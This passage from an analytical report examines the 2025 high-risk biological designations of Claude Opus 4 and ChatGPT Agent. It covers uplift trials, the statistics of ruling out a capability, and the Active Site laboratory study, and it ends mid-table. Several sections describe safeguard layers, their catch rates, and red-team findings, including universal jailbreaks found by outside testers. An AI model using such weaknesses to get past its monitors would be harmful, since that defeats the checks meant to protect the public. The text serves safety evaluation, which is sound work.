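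These experts saw potential for substantial uplift, but mainly for graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate with some biology, who fits OpenAI's definition of a novice, would still need practical skills and critical judgement. The agent made mistakes that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a semi-experienced person. The experts thought the real threat was a resourceful, persistent novice. Their opinion therefore supports the claim that the agent could greatly help some people, but only conditionally supports the claim about novices that defines the High threshold.

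Specialists from Signature Science also tested whether the model could help design new biological threats, an ability relevant to OpenAI's higher threshold, Critical. The model could pull together published research, but the specialists saw no significant uplift in designing threats that were new, feasible and dangerous. They rated none of the exchanges as Critical.

### What browsing and tools added

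A chat model without tools answers from what it learned in training, but ChatGPT Agent can also read web pages, operate a visual browser, run code and access a user's connected accounts. An attacker could in principle use it to find scattered research, operate scientific software and complete practical tasks.

The evidence supports the first of these uses. In addition to SecureBio's findings, OpenAI reported that browsing raised scores on the unpublished tacit-knowledge questions by 4 points for deep research, 7 for o3, and "some" for ChatGPT Agent. The evidence for the other uses is much weaker. The agent wrote good code for one design task but failed to run the software in another, and the seven experts found it worse at carrying out tasks than at answering questions. These faults could not give OpenAI much lasting reassurance, because an update can fix problems of this kind.

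Browsing also made the test results harder to interpret. A model that can search the web may find a test's published answers and score well without having the skill being tested, a problem called contamination. OpenAI had measured this effect by testing deep research on hacking puzzles. On university-level puzzles, the success rate with browsing fell from 56.8% to 39% once OpenAI removed attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions. The remaining advantage over the model without browsing was within the margin of error.

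ProtocolQA is the only automated test on which ChatGPT Agent took the lead, and it comes from a published dataset, so the agent could have found answers online. Unpublished biology tests avoid this problem. OpenAI had tried to filter out contaminated results, so the lead may be real. A model that finds useful facts online would help an attacker, but a real laboratory problem has no answer key to find. Browsing seems to have improved the agent's handling of scientific literature, while its other tools mostly added to the uncertainty about what it could do.

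### What OpenAI's staff said

Boaz Barak, the member of OpenAI's technical staff who called an unprotected release "deeply irresponsible", went further in the same post and rejected the idea that models only provide information people could find by searching. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as writing that this "may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today" and that "the risk is very real".

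The tacit-knowledge results partly support him, since the models outscored about 80% of the PhD experts on questions about things researchers rarely write down. However, SecureBio's clearest gain was on questions whose answers were in published papers. That gain fits the more modest claim that the agent can find and explain material a novice would struggle to locate or understand.

Barak also argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. He thought that an agent without safeguards "could narrow that knowledge gap" and give advice closer to an expert's. His argument leaves open how far good advice can replace laboratory skill.

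Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, described the High threshold more loosely than the framework does. In a post reproduced in *GPT Agent is standing by*, a commentary on the launch, she wrote that a model is High if it could significantly lower barriers to misuse before any safety controls are applied, "even if risk isn't certain". On her reading, a credible possibility is enough, whereas the framework says that a High model "can provide" meaningful help to novices, which is an ability a model either has or lacks. Gu also wrote of the time "before we reached High capability", as if OpenAI had definitely reached it, while repeating that the company had no definitive evidence of this. She said the safeguards would be an operational requirement for more capable models from then on, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* applies the High label to that model's reasoning version.

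Some press coverage dropped the qualification. Nolan's headline said the agent had "the ability to aid" weapons development, although the article reported both Barak's and Gu's doubts. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* kept the word "might" and noted that the agent performed much like o3 on several tests.

### The safeguards OpenAI added

Until July 2025, OpenAI had argued that its models were safe to release because they were not capable enough to cause severe harm. With ChatGPT Agent, it argued for the first time that safeguards made a release safe. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* calls them "load-bearing" for that reason.

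OpenAI and outside specialists developed a threat model in which an attacker would have to question the agent persistently for weeks or months. OpenAI therefore focused on universal jailbreaks, as Anthropic had. It trained the agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed, actionable help on research that could be used for good or harm. It also applied the safeguards to experts seeking help with known threats, although the High threshold refers only to novices.

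A fast classifier checks all of the agent's traffic and passes anything related to biology to a reasoning model, which decides whether the content is safe to show. OpenAI also bans users who seek help with biological weapons, may report extreme cases to the police, and pays selected researchers to look for universal jailbreaks. When the agent was released, OpenAI was building a programme to give vetted scientists a less restricted version.

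The card reports how each layer performed on its own:

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own training | Difficult prompts from testers with relevant PhDs | 87.9% safe responses (o4-mini: 77.9%) |
| The agent's own training | Risky prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% safe responses (o4-mini: 90.5%) |
| Biology classifier | Samples representing real traffic | Caught 96.0% of biology content |
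| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately difficult cases | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content; 64.7% of its alarms were correct |

The reasoning monitor's test set included examples that an earlier version had misclassified, so the monitor should do better on ordinary traffic. But a determined attacker would also try difficult cases. If the three layers failed independently at these rates, about 2% of the hardest attempts would get through. They may not, since a request that gets past the agent could also get past a monitor, and the card gives no rate for the whole system. A month earlier, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) had quoted a call for "near perfection", with people quickly catching whatever the automated systems missed.

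Outside testers found weaknesses. Sixteen people with relevant PhDs submitted 179 sets of conversations, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. For each of those 16, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was acceptable. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three partial vulnerabilities. It concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the defences relied heavily on one type of monitoring.

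The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched all of them. The institute had access to internal material that an ordinary attacker would not see. According to Transformer, this may have been the first time a government body had directly made a model safer. The institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested only the safeguards, so their work provides no evidence about whether the agent had reached High capability.

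OpenAI accepted that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release. It judged the remaining risk low enough because such attacks are hard to find, it bans offenders, and it expected to find and fix publicly known ones. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* doubts that bans will work against people who open several accounts, though OpenAI says it has measures against this. The analysis also finds it unclear whether OpenAI was claiming to meet its framework's High security standard, since the system card gives few details about protection against theft. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, praises OpenAI for applying the label without definitive evidence but leaves open whether the safeguards will prevent misuse.

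### An uplift trial with the safeguards switched on

The system card does contain an experiment with novices, though OpenAI ran it to test the safeguards. An outside firm recruited contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. Each had at least a day to get used to ChatGPT Agent and then took two one-hour quizzes about creating biological threats. For one quiz they could use search engines and other resources but no language model, and for the other they could also use the agent.

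On one topic, people averaged 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it, and on the other, 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. Each average came from 33 to 48 people. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations, and neither effect was significantly larger than that. The published figures imply an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation on the first topic and almost none on the second.

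A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. On the first topic, the margins of error allow for anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI cites the study as showing that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift", but a test for large effects can't support a conclusion that broad.

The study's participants used the product as customers would, with refusals and early protections in place. A low score could mean that the underlying model couldn't help much, or that the safeguards blocked substantial help it could have given. The study therefore doesn't show whether the model had crossed the High threshold, which concerns its ability without safeguards.

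### How the evidence compares with Anthropic's

Anthropic came closer than OpenAI to measuring the kind of uplift that its threshold describes. Its weapons-planning trial compared people using an unrestricted Claude Opus 4 with a control group, which let it quantify how much the model helped. OpenAI had no such measurement, only test scores that had barely changed since o3, a gain on literature searches, and the opinions of experts who had used the agent for a few hours. Both companies' experts said the models gave uneven help and made serious errors.

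OpenAI's designation is therefore weaker evidence about ChatGPT Agent itself. It mainly reflects the company's view that a series of models had come too close to the threshold for it to keep treating each new one as safe without stronger protections. That view may well have been correct, and wrongly treating a model as safe could have done serious harm, but the same view would have justified a High label for o3 almost as well.

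Anthropic's advantage is limited because its groups were small and did no laboratory work. OpenAI's novice study was several times larger, and its control group, which had search engines but no language model, reasonably matched the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's framework. If OpenAI had given another group the helpful-only agent, it could have measured the model's uplift on written tasks and, separately, how much of that uplift the safeguards removed. In June, OpenAI mentioned further research in which novices would attempt harmless laboratory tasks, but it applied the High label without results from any such study.

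## What can be inferred when a developer cannot rule out a capability?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published an estimate of how likely it was that its model had crossed the threshold, so outsiders have to infer that probability from the decision to designate the model high-risk. The inference depends on how probable a danger must be before the benefits of safeguards outweigh their drawbacks, and on how often a developer would give the same designation to a model that lacked the dangerous capability.

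### The probability at which protection pays

Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, and L the expected harm from releasing it without protections if it does. The protections cost C whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous, and they prevent a share r of the harm. C covers computing and staff time, and also the nuisance to legitimate scientists when a filter blocks their questions. Without protections, the expected loss is pL. With them, it is C plus the harm that still gets through, p(1 − r)L. Protection is the cheaper choice when C + p(1 − r)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

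p > p*, where p* = C/(rL)

For example, if C = 1, L = 100 and r = 0.5, then p* is 2%. A developer that put the probability at 5% would be right to apply the protections, even though 19 out of 20 models with that probability would lack the capability.

Doctors have used this rule since 1980 to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the original version as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. For a developer, B is rL − C and H is C, which gives C/(rL) again. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, a doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but wants near certainty before starting chemotherapy. ASL-3 resembles the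 malaria case, since its safeguards were put in place at a reasonable cost to the company, according to Anthropic (2026).

Cheaper protections lower p*, so an outsider can conclude less from their use. If C fell to 0.1 in the example, a probability of 0.2% would be enough to justify them. Building a classifier accounts for much of its cost, so a company that already has one can add it to the next model for less. Later labels should therefore be weaker evidence than the first, other things being equal. Weak protections have the opposite effect. With r = 0.1, p* rises to 10%, and a developer with a seriously worrying model might do better to hold it back than to release it with safeguards that barely work.

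L is much harder to estimate than C, and reasonable estimates could differ by a factor of ten or more. Djulbegovic and colleagues also add a weight for how much the decision-maker minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. A company that cared five times as much about its own costs as about harm to others would have a p* of 10% instead of 2%. Two developers with identical test results could therefore decide differently without either misreading them.

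The rule also limits the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Critics object that the principle could justify any measure against any conceivable danger. Under the rule, with the example's original values, a 1% chance of the capability would not justify the protections. But neither company has published its C, L or r, so outsiders cannot check where its p* lay. If the decision-makers followed the rule, their label shows only that they put the probability of the capability above p*.

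### How much a label should change an estimate

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a high-risk label should change the probability that a model has a dangerous capability. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new models have the capability, and developers label 95% of those 100 and 40% of the other 900 as high-risk. They will then label 95 models with the capability and 360 without it, so 21% of the 455 labelled models have it. Of the 545 unlabelled models, only 5 do, or about 1%.

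In this invented case, the label raises the probability that the model has the capability from 10% to 21%, so the capability is still probably absent. If the developer rules the capability out, the probability falls to about 1%. The label multiplies the odds by 2.4, while a ruling-out divides them by 12. A ruling-out is more informative because these developers, as cautious developers should, rarely miss a dangerous model but often label a harmless one.

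A developer that applied the label only on strong proof would produce the opposite result. If it labelled 60% of dangerous models and 2% of harmless ones, a label would raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 77%, while the absence of one would lower it only to 4%. A label is more informative than its absence when the percentage of dangerous models labelled is closer to 50% than the percentage of harmless models labelled.

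*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a demanding rule of this kind. The researchers used it at Amazon to test a model before release, in a study where 527 non-experts wrote attack plans with or without the model and experts graded the plans without knowing which was which. They counted uplift as "material" only if the difference was statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons and was at least 10% of the scoring scale. Both conditions had to hold for plans written from scratch and for plans revised with the model's help. Chance would seldom produce a result that met all these requirements, so meeting them is strong evidence of uplift, but failing to meet them, as happened for biology, is much weaker evidence of safety.

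Researchers disagree about how strict such a rule should be. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that the Bonferroni correction, which Gupta and colleagues chose, can hide real risks. They want researchers to publish the corrected and uncorrected results together, because they consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm.

For the 2025 labels, the most important unknown is how often the two companies would have labelled a harmless model. If a company had settled on the label before testing, that rate could be close to 100%. If the rate were 90% in the invented case, a label would raise the probability only from 10% to 10.5%. Anthropic decided in advance to protect its next top model, which tends to make its label weaker evidence of capability.

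Treating a high-risk label as evidence separate from the published test results that led to it counts those results twice. For someone who has read the results, the label adds only what the company knew and didn't publish. That unpublished information may matter, since Anthropic withholds some of its CBRN thresholds and results as too sensitive and does not publish the nuclear and radiological tests it runs with the US Department of Energy.

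A second precautionary label adds very little evidence if it rests on the same reasoning and tests as the first. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card uses almost the same sentence about lacking definitive evidence as the one for ChatGPT Agent. Someone who treated two such labels as independent would raise their estimated probability of the capability from 10% to 21% and then to 39%.

### Why a harmless model can fail to be ruled out

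Engineers in fields such as aviation write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one for a language model. It rests on an "inability argument", the claim that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The claim is divided into several capability limits, with evidence that the model is below each one. Anthropic makes this kind of argument when it keeps a model at ASL-2.

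*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what a developer has to establish for such an argument:

- Its testers have found the ways in which someone could use an unrestricted model to cause unacceptable harm.
- They have designed test tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans.
- The model fails the tasks, even after fine-tuning.
- The fine-tuning reliably draws out what the model can do.
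- The model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use.
- The testers are about as good as real users, and the model itself, at finding dangerous strategies.

Only the third point is about the model's score. A developer can also fail to rule out a capability because it doubts its testers or can't predict what users will discover in six months. Establishing all six points would show that the model is safe, but failing to establish one does not show that it is dangerous. Suppose a developer had a 90% chance of establishing each point for a harmless model, independently of the others. It would establish all six only 53% of the time, and would have to treat nearly half of its harmless models as dangerous.

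### What Anthropic's trial could rule out

Equivalence testing is a standard statistical method for showing that an effect is too small to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that an ordinary significance test can't show this, because a non-significant result means only that the data would not be surprising if the effect were zero. In a small study, that may be true even when the effect is large. Researchers often forget this. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the conclusion rested on a non-significant result.

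An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption. The researcher sets a threshold at the smallest effect that would matter, assumes that the true effect is at least that large, and checks whether the data contradict this. Only the upper limit matters for ruling out a dangerous capability. To conclude with 95% confidence that the true uplift is below the threshold, the researcher needs the upper confidence limit to be below it, not just the average result. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for uplift studies, with limits set in advance and enough participants to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern.

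Anthropic's weapons-planning trial can be checked in this way. People with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% and people without it 25%, a ratio of 2.52 (Anthropic gives 2.53, presumably from unrounded scores). The limit for acceptable risk is 2.8. Both averages carry the undefined margin of 13 points. By a common approximation, the logarithm of the ratio has a standard error (SE) of √[(s₁/63)² + (s₀/25)²], where s₁ and s₀ are the standard errors of the two averages. The 95% interval then runs from 2.52 ÷ e^(1.96 × SE) to 2.52 × e^(1.96 × SE). Ruling out a capability requires a one-sided upper limit, which uses 1.645 in place of 1.96. The table gives the results for the possible meanings of the margins, along with the upper limit for Claude Sonnet 4.

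| Meaning of the margin | 95% interval, Opus 4 | One-sided upper limit, Opus 4 | One-sided upper limit, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence limits | 1.4 to 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Standard errors | 0.8 to 7.5 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| Standard deviations, with nine people per group | 1.7 to 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

On all three readings of the margin, the upper limit for Opus 4 is above 2.8. Anthropic was therefore right that the trial could not rule out ASL-3, even though the measured uplift was in the acceptable range. The trial also did not establish a dangerous level of uplift for Opus 4, since all three intervals extend well below 2.8. For Sonnet 4, the upper limit is below 2.8 on two of the three readings, though only just on one of them. This gives some statistical support for treating the two models differently.

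These intervals are rough because the approximation assumes large samples, and Anthropic had 8 to 10 people in each group. It is least reliable if the margins are standard errors, because the control group's true average could then be close to zero, which would make the ratio extremely large. In that case, Fieller's method, which is more exact, gives no finite limit. The approximation also conflicts with a standard approximation for the difference between the averages. The ratio's interval of 0.8 to 7.5 includes 1, which would mean no uplift, but the same figures give a difference of 38 points with an interval of 2 to 74, which excludes zero.

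Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio of scores with the model to scores without it as the main measure, because it is easy to understand and to compare across tasks. If people score nothing without the model, the ratio becomes infinite, and they propose treating this as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability. That is reasonable for a task that people either complete or don't. On a marking scale, however, a trivial gain can produce an enormous ratio if the control group scores close to zero, so a trial should also report the difference in points.

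A larger trial might have settled this. If the averages had stayed the same and the margins were standard deviations, about 80 people per group would have brought the upper limit for Opus 4 down to 2.8. Under the other interpretations of the margins, it would have taken several hundred people or more in total. According to Lakens, a trial needs about 70 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of half a standard deviation when the true effect is zero.

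Anthropic's actual standard is even stricter because its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also requires headroom. For example, if better prompting might raise the uplift by a fifth (an invented figure), the upper limit would have to be below about 2.3.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent* system card explains that its confidence intervals for automated tests capture the randomness in a model's repeated attempts at the same questions, but not all the variation between questions, so they can be too narrow when a test is very small. A low score with a narrow interval is therefore not enough to rule out a capability if the model might have scored higher on other questions.

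### Three causes of a failure to rule out

A developer may be unable to rule out a capability because a good test gave a result near the threshold, because its tests are saturated, or because nobody has run a trial large enough to tell. These causes justify very different conclusions about the model. The percentages in the table are invented and start from a 10% probability that the capability is present.

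| Cause | Example | Chance of this result if the capability is present | Chance if it is absent | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result near the threshold | Uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4, against a limit of 2.8 | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| Saturated tests | Virology questions on which older models already beat experts | 95% | 60% | 15% |
| Missing or underpowered trial | No trial of ChatGPT Agent with its refusals removed | 90% | 90% | 10% |

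A result near the threshold is evidence about the model if the test measures something close to the danger and the threshold is set sensibly. Anthropic's trial meets the first condition fairly well. The second is harder to judge because Anthropic has not published the analysis behind its threshold of 2.8.

A high score on a saturated test removes a reason for reassurance but is little evidence that a model is dangerous. Even GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI had never treated as High, scored above the human average on the company's virology troubleshooting questions, so passing that test cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. Ho and Berg report that models mostly scored below experts on public multiple-choice biology tests in early 2023 and have since reached nearly perfect scores on most of them. In February 2026, Anthropic called the resulting situation a "zone of ambiguity".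 Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high.

An outsider can infer almost nothing about a model from the absence of a trial, and only slightly more from an underpowered trial, one with too few participants or too few successes to detect the effect being studied. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a study of novices doing laboratory work, shows how easily a trial can end up underpowered. Its planners assumed that 18.8% of people with only the internet would complete the core tasks, compared with 40.4% of people who also had a language model, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. The researchers later calculated that they had had about a 36% chance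 of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also reports too few participants for statistically significant results, and argues that such studies are more useful for observing how a model helps people than for testing whether it does.

These causes contributed in different proportions to the two designations of 2025. Anthropic had a measured result near a preset limit. OpenAI also described its model as near the threshold ("on the cusp"), but this was its reviewers' judgement, and the company published no measurement of the distance. Anthropic's label should therefore shift an estimate of capability somewhat more than OpenAI's.

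### Is losing the ability to rule out evidence of growth?

In February 2025 Anthropic could show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the CBRN-3 threshold, but in May it could not show this for Claude Opus 4. One might argue that this change is evidence of growing capability, whatever the absolute level, because a developer stops being able to rule out a capability only when its models get better.

If the tests and the standard of proof stay the same, a change from "ruled out" to "cannot rule out" indicates that capability rose, but not by how much. If a developer rules out a capability only for scores below 50%, a rise from 49% to 51% changes the model's status, while a rise from 51% to 79% does not. The scores are better evidence, and the change of status adds little once a reader knows how far uplift rose in the planning trial from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.

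A developer can also become unable to rule out a capability for reasons unrelated to any improvement in the model. It may adopt a stricter standard of proof, or drop a test after finding the answers online. A change in the grading rubric could have the same effect, although Deloitte's new rubric happened to make ruling out a capability easier.

What can be inferred also depends on whether the developer has harder tests left. When Anthropic tested whether Opus 4 could work autonomously, one task was to write an efficient program for removing near-duplicate lines from a file. The model succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts, above the 20% mark, and Anthropic declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out. But Opus 4 solved an average of only 16.6 out of 42 difficult software problems, below the 50% mark, and all the Anthropic researchers who took part in a survey agreed that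 the model could not do the job of an entry-level colleague. Anthropic could therefore still rule out its threshold for automated AI research, whereas in biology it had fewer good tests left.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The same difficulty had already arisen in biology, an unrelated field, so a general improvement in models is a more likely explanation than a fault in one set of biology questions. However, the same pattern would appear if models could now pass short, inexpensive tests in every field while the practical obstacles to causing harm had not changed. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but found that more powerful models are available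 by the time such studies finish.

The argument therefore supports little beyond what the scores already showed, which is that models had improved at what the tests measure. It is weak evidence that the models had become more useful to a novice with a real laboratory problem.

### The tested model and the released product

Both labels describe models without their safeguards, but most attackers will have access only to the released product, which has them. In the decision rule, if the capability is present, L applies to the tested model and (1 − r)L to the released one.

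A high-risk label can therefore coincide with attackers getting less help. As an invented example, suppose an old model could give an attacker 10 units of help and its light safeguards block 20% of it, leaving 8. A new model could give 15 units, but the developer labels it high-risk and adds safeguards that block 60%, leaving 6. An ordinary customer can then get a quarter less help than before, even though the model's capability has grown by half, while someone who stole the new model's weights would still have all 15 units.

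Getting past a model's safeguards doesn't always give an attacker its full capability. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks make the model considerably less capable, which reduces their value for the long technical projects that worry the company most. Tests on helpful-only versions, which have refusals removed, may also underestimate a model's capability, because removing refusals can change other things about the model. On one of the long virology tasks, the finished Claude 4 models scored higher than the helpful-only versions Anthropic had used for its tests.

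Measuring what a thief could obtain from a model requires testing it before safeguards are added. Measuring what a customer could obtain requires at least one more round of testing afterward. Gupta and colleagues tested a model before release, added training and content filters where it had reached their limits, and then repeated the test on the protected version, which no longer reached those limits.

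### How to record a label

Someone who tracks what AI allows attackers to do can treat a designation as an offensive signal, an observation that should change their estimate, as long as they record its uncertainty. It is accurate to write "In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3", but false to write that the model can help novices make biological weapons. Comparing the accurate entry with another company's label also requires the threshold's baseline and the reason Anthropic could not rule the capability out.

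| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2025 | July 2025 |
| Domain | CBRN weapons; own tests in biology only | Biological and chemical; biology as the indicator |
| Threshold and baseline | CBRN-3; online resources of 2023 | High; tools of 2021 |
| Finding | Not ruled out, not demonstrated | No definitive evidence; treated as High |
| Main cause | Uplift near a preset limit in a small trial | Small gain over models that OpenAI already judged close |
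| Other causes | Saturated virology test; label planned in advance | Tests that older models also passed; no trial of the unrestricted agent |
| Version tested | Mostly with safeguards removed | Mostly helpful-only |
| Version released | With ASL-3 protections | With safeguards for High capability |

Each entry should carry the date of the company's decision, because the company may have tested an earlier version of the model, and models it had already released may have had the ability. If OpenAI was right that o3 was already on the cusp, an entry for July 2025 marks when the company changed how it treated its models, though their capability may have changed little that month. A rising count of labelled models is therefore a poor measure of how fast the danger is growing.

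Anyone tracking capabilities who needs a number could multiply the odds of a dangerous capability by a factor between 1 and 3 and record the reason for the choice. The factor would be nearer 3 when a result is close to the threshold and nearer 1 when a trial is missing. This range is a judgement, and the starting probability will usually affect the answer more. The tracker should have a separate entry for what the released product offers attackers, based on tests of the safeguards.

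The entry also has to stay open to revision. Anthropic has said that it might still remove the protections from Opus 4. If a developer removes protections after a well-powered trial, the tracker's estimate should drop, probably by more than the original label raised it. If the developer never returns to the question, the entry should stay as it was, because the passage of time is not evidence that the model has the capability.

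## Did later studies find the uplift that could not be ruled out?

The best laboratory evidence so far suggests that mid-2025 models did not make novices much more successful at practical biology. On written and computer-based tests, however, novices with models of the same generation answered correctly more than three times as often as novices without them.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and at OpenAI published the best-known early studies in 2024. RAND's participants planned a biological attack with or without a language model. OpenAI asked 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students to work out how to create a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. Neither team found a statistically significant uplift, although accuracy rose by about 0.9 points out of 10 for OpenAI's experts and about 0.25 for its students. Both studies assessed only written answers, and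 RAND's participants used ordinary public models, which refused some requests. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the early research and called for more rigorous studies that target biological risk more precisely.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research organisation formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran a much more demanding study from 26 June to 22 August 2025. It recruited 153 adults in the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. Active Site then randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each person could attend up to 156 hours of work in a laboratory, split into 39 four-hour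 sessions. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together they model how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The core sequence of tasks was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and they could not ask anyone for help. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

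The AI group could use any language model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 at the start, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 from August. The companies' safety classifiers were off. Unlike the helpful-only versions that OpenAI tested, the models may still have been trained to refuse some requests, but this should have mattered little because the tasks were harmless.

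#### Results

Four people with language models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The difference slightly favours the internet group but is far from statistically significant. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the comparison is so imprecise because people had to succeed at all three tasks, which makes the overall success rate the product of three probabilities. That rate was so low that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

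The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. Cell culture came closest to significance, with success rates of 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. A gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur about 2.5% of the time if AI had no effect. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. The cell culture results are the clearest sign of a benefit in the trial, but they could be a chance finding because the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests.

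People in the AI group also tended to get further through the tasks. The researchers divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. The exception was the final step of assembling DNA. In a statistical model, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

Because so few people completed the core sequence, the researchers also pooled data from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which they built after seeing the results. The table gives uplift as the ratio of success with AI to success without it.

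| What the ratio measures | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, from the raw counts | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core sequence, from the pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A "typical" task of this kind, from the pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

#### Which sizes of uplift the trial excludes

All three intervals exclude a threefold or greater uplift for novices under these conditions, but they are consistent with anything from some harm to a doubling. A standard method for comparing two percentages, applied to the raw counts, gives a range from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7.

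The intervals also lie below both of Anthropic's reference points, 2.8 and 5 times. Anthropic meant those figures for real-world trials, so the Active Site trial in that respect matches them better than the company's own trial of written plans. The comparison is still rough because Anthropic's ratios compared marks for a plan that covered acquiring a weapon, while Active Site compared completion rates for laboratory tasks and supplied the laboratory and the materials.

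A modest benefit at each stage could also compound over a long project. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 at each of five independent stages, the overall success rate would rise almost sixfold. The core sequence showed no sign of such compounding, but it had only three stages and very few successes.

The result was lower than specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) had forecast. They expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that the outcome surprised most of them and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' views on biological risk moved closer together once they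 knew the result and one another's predictions. They thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The 2025 trial rules out an effect of that size for the models it tested.

### Written and computer-based tests

Much of the concern in 2025 came from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, released that April. Each question describes a practical problem and offers a set of statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every correct statement. The experts who provided the human baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1%, and o3 outperformed nearly all of them.

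This compares practical knowledge. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Scores from different developers may not be comparable. In the version that report describes, 172 of the 279 questions need images, and the report's results cover only the text questions.

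A model's score also doesn't show whether a novice could get the same answers from it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI. They gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had only the internet, while others could also use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

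Overall accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about 3.4 times as high. The researchers describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
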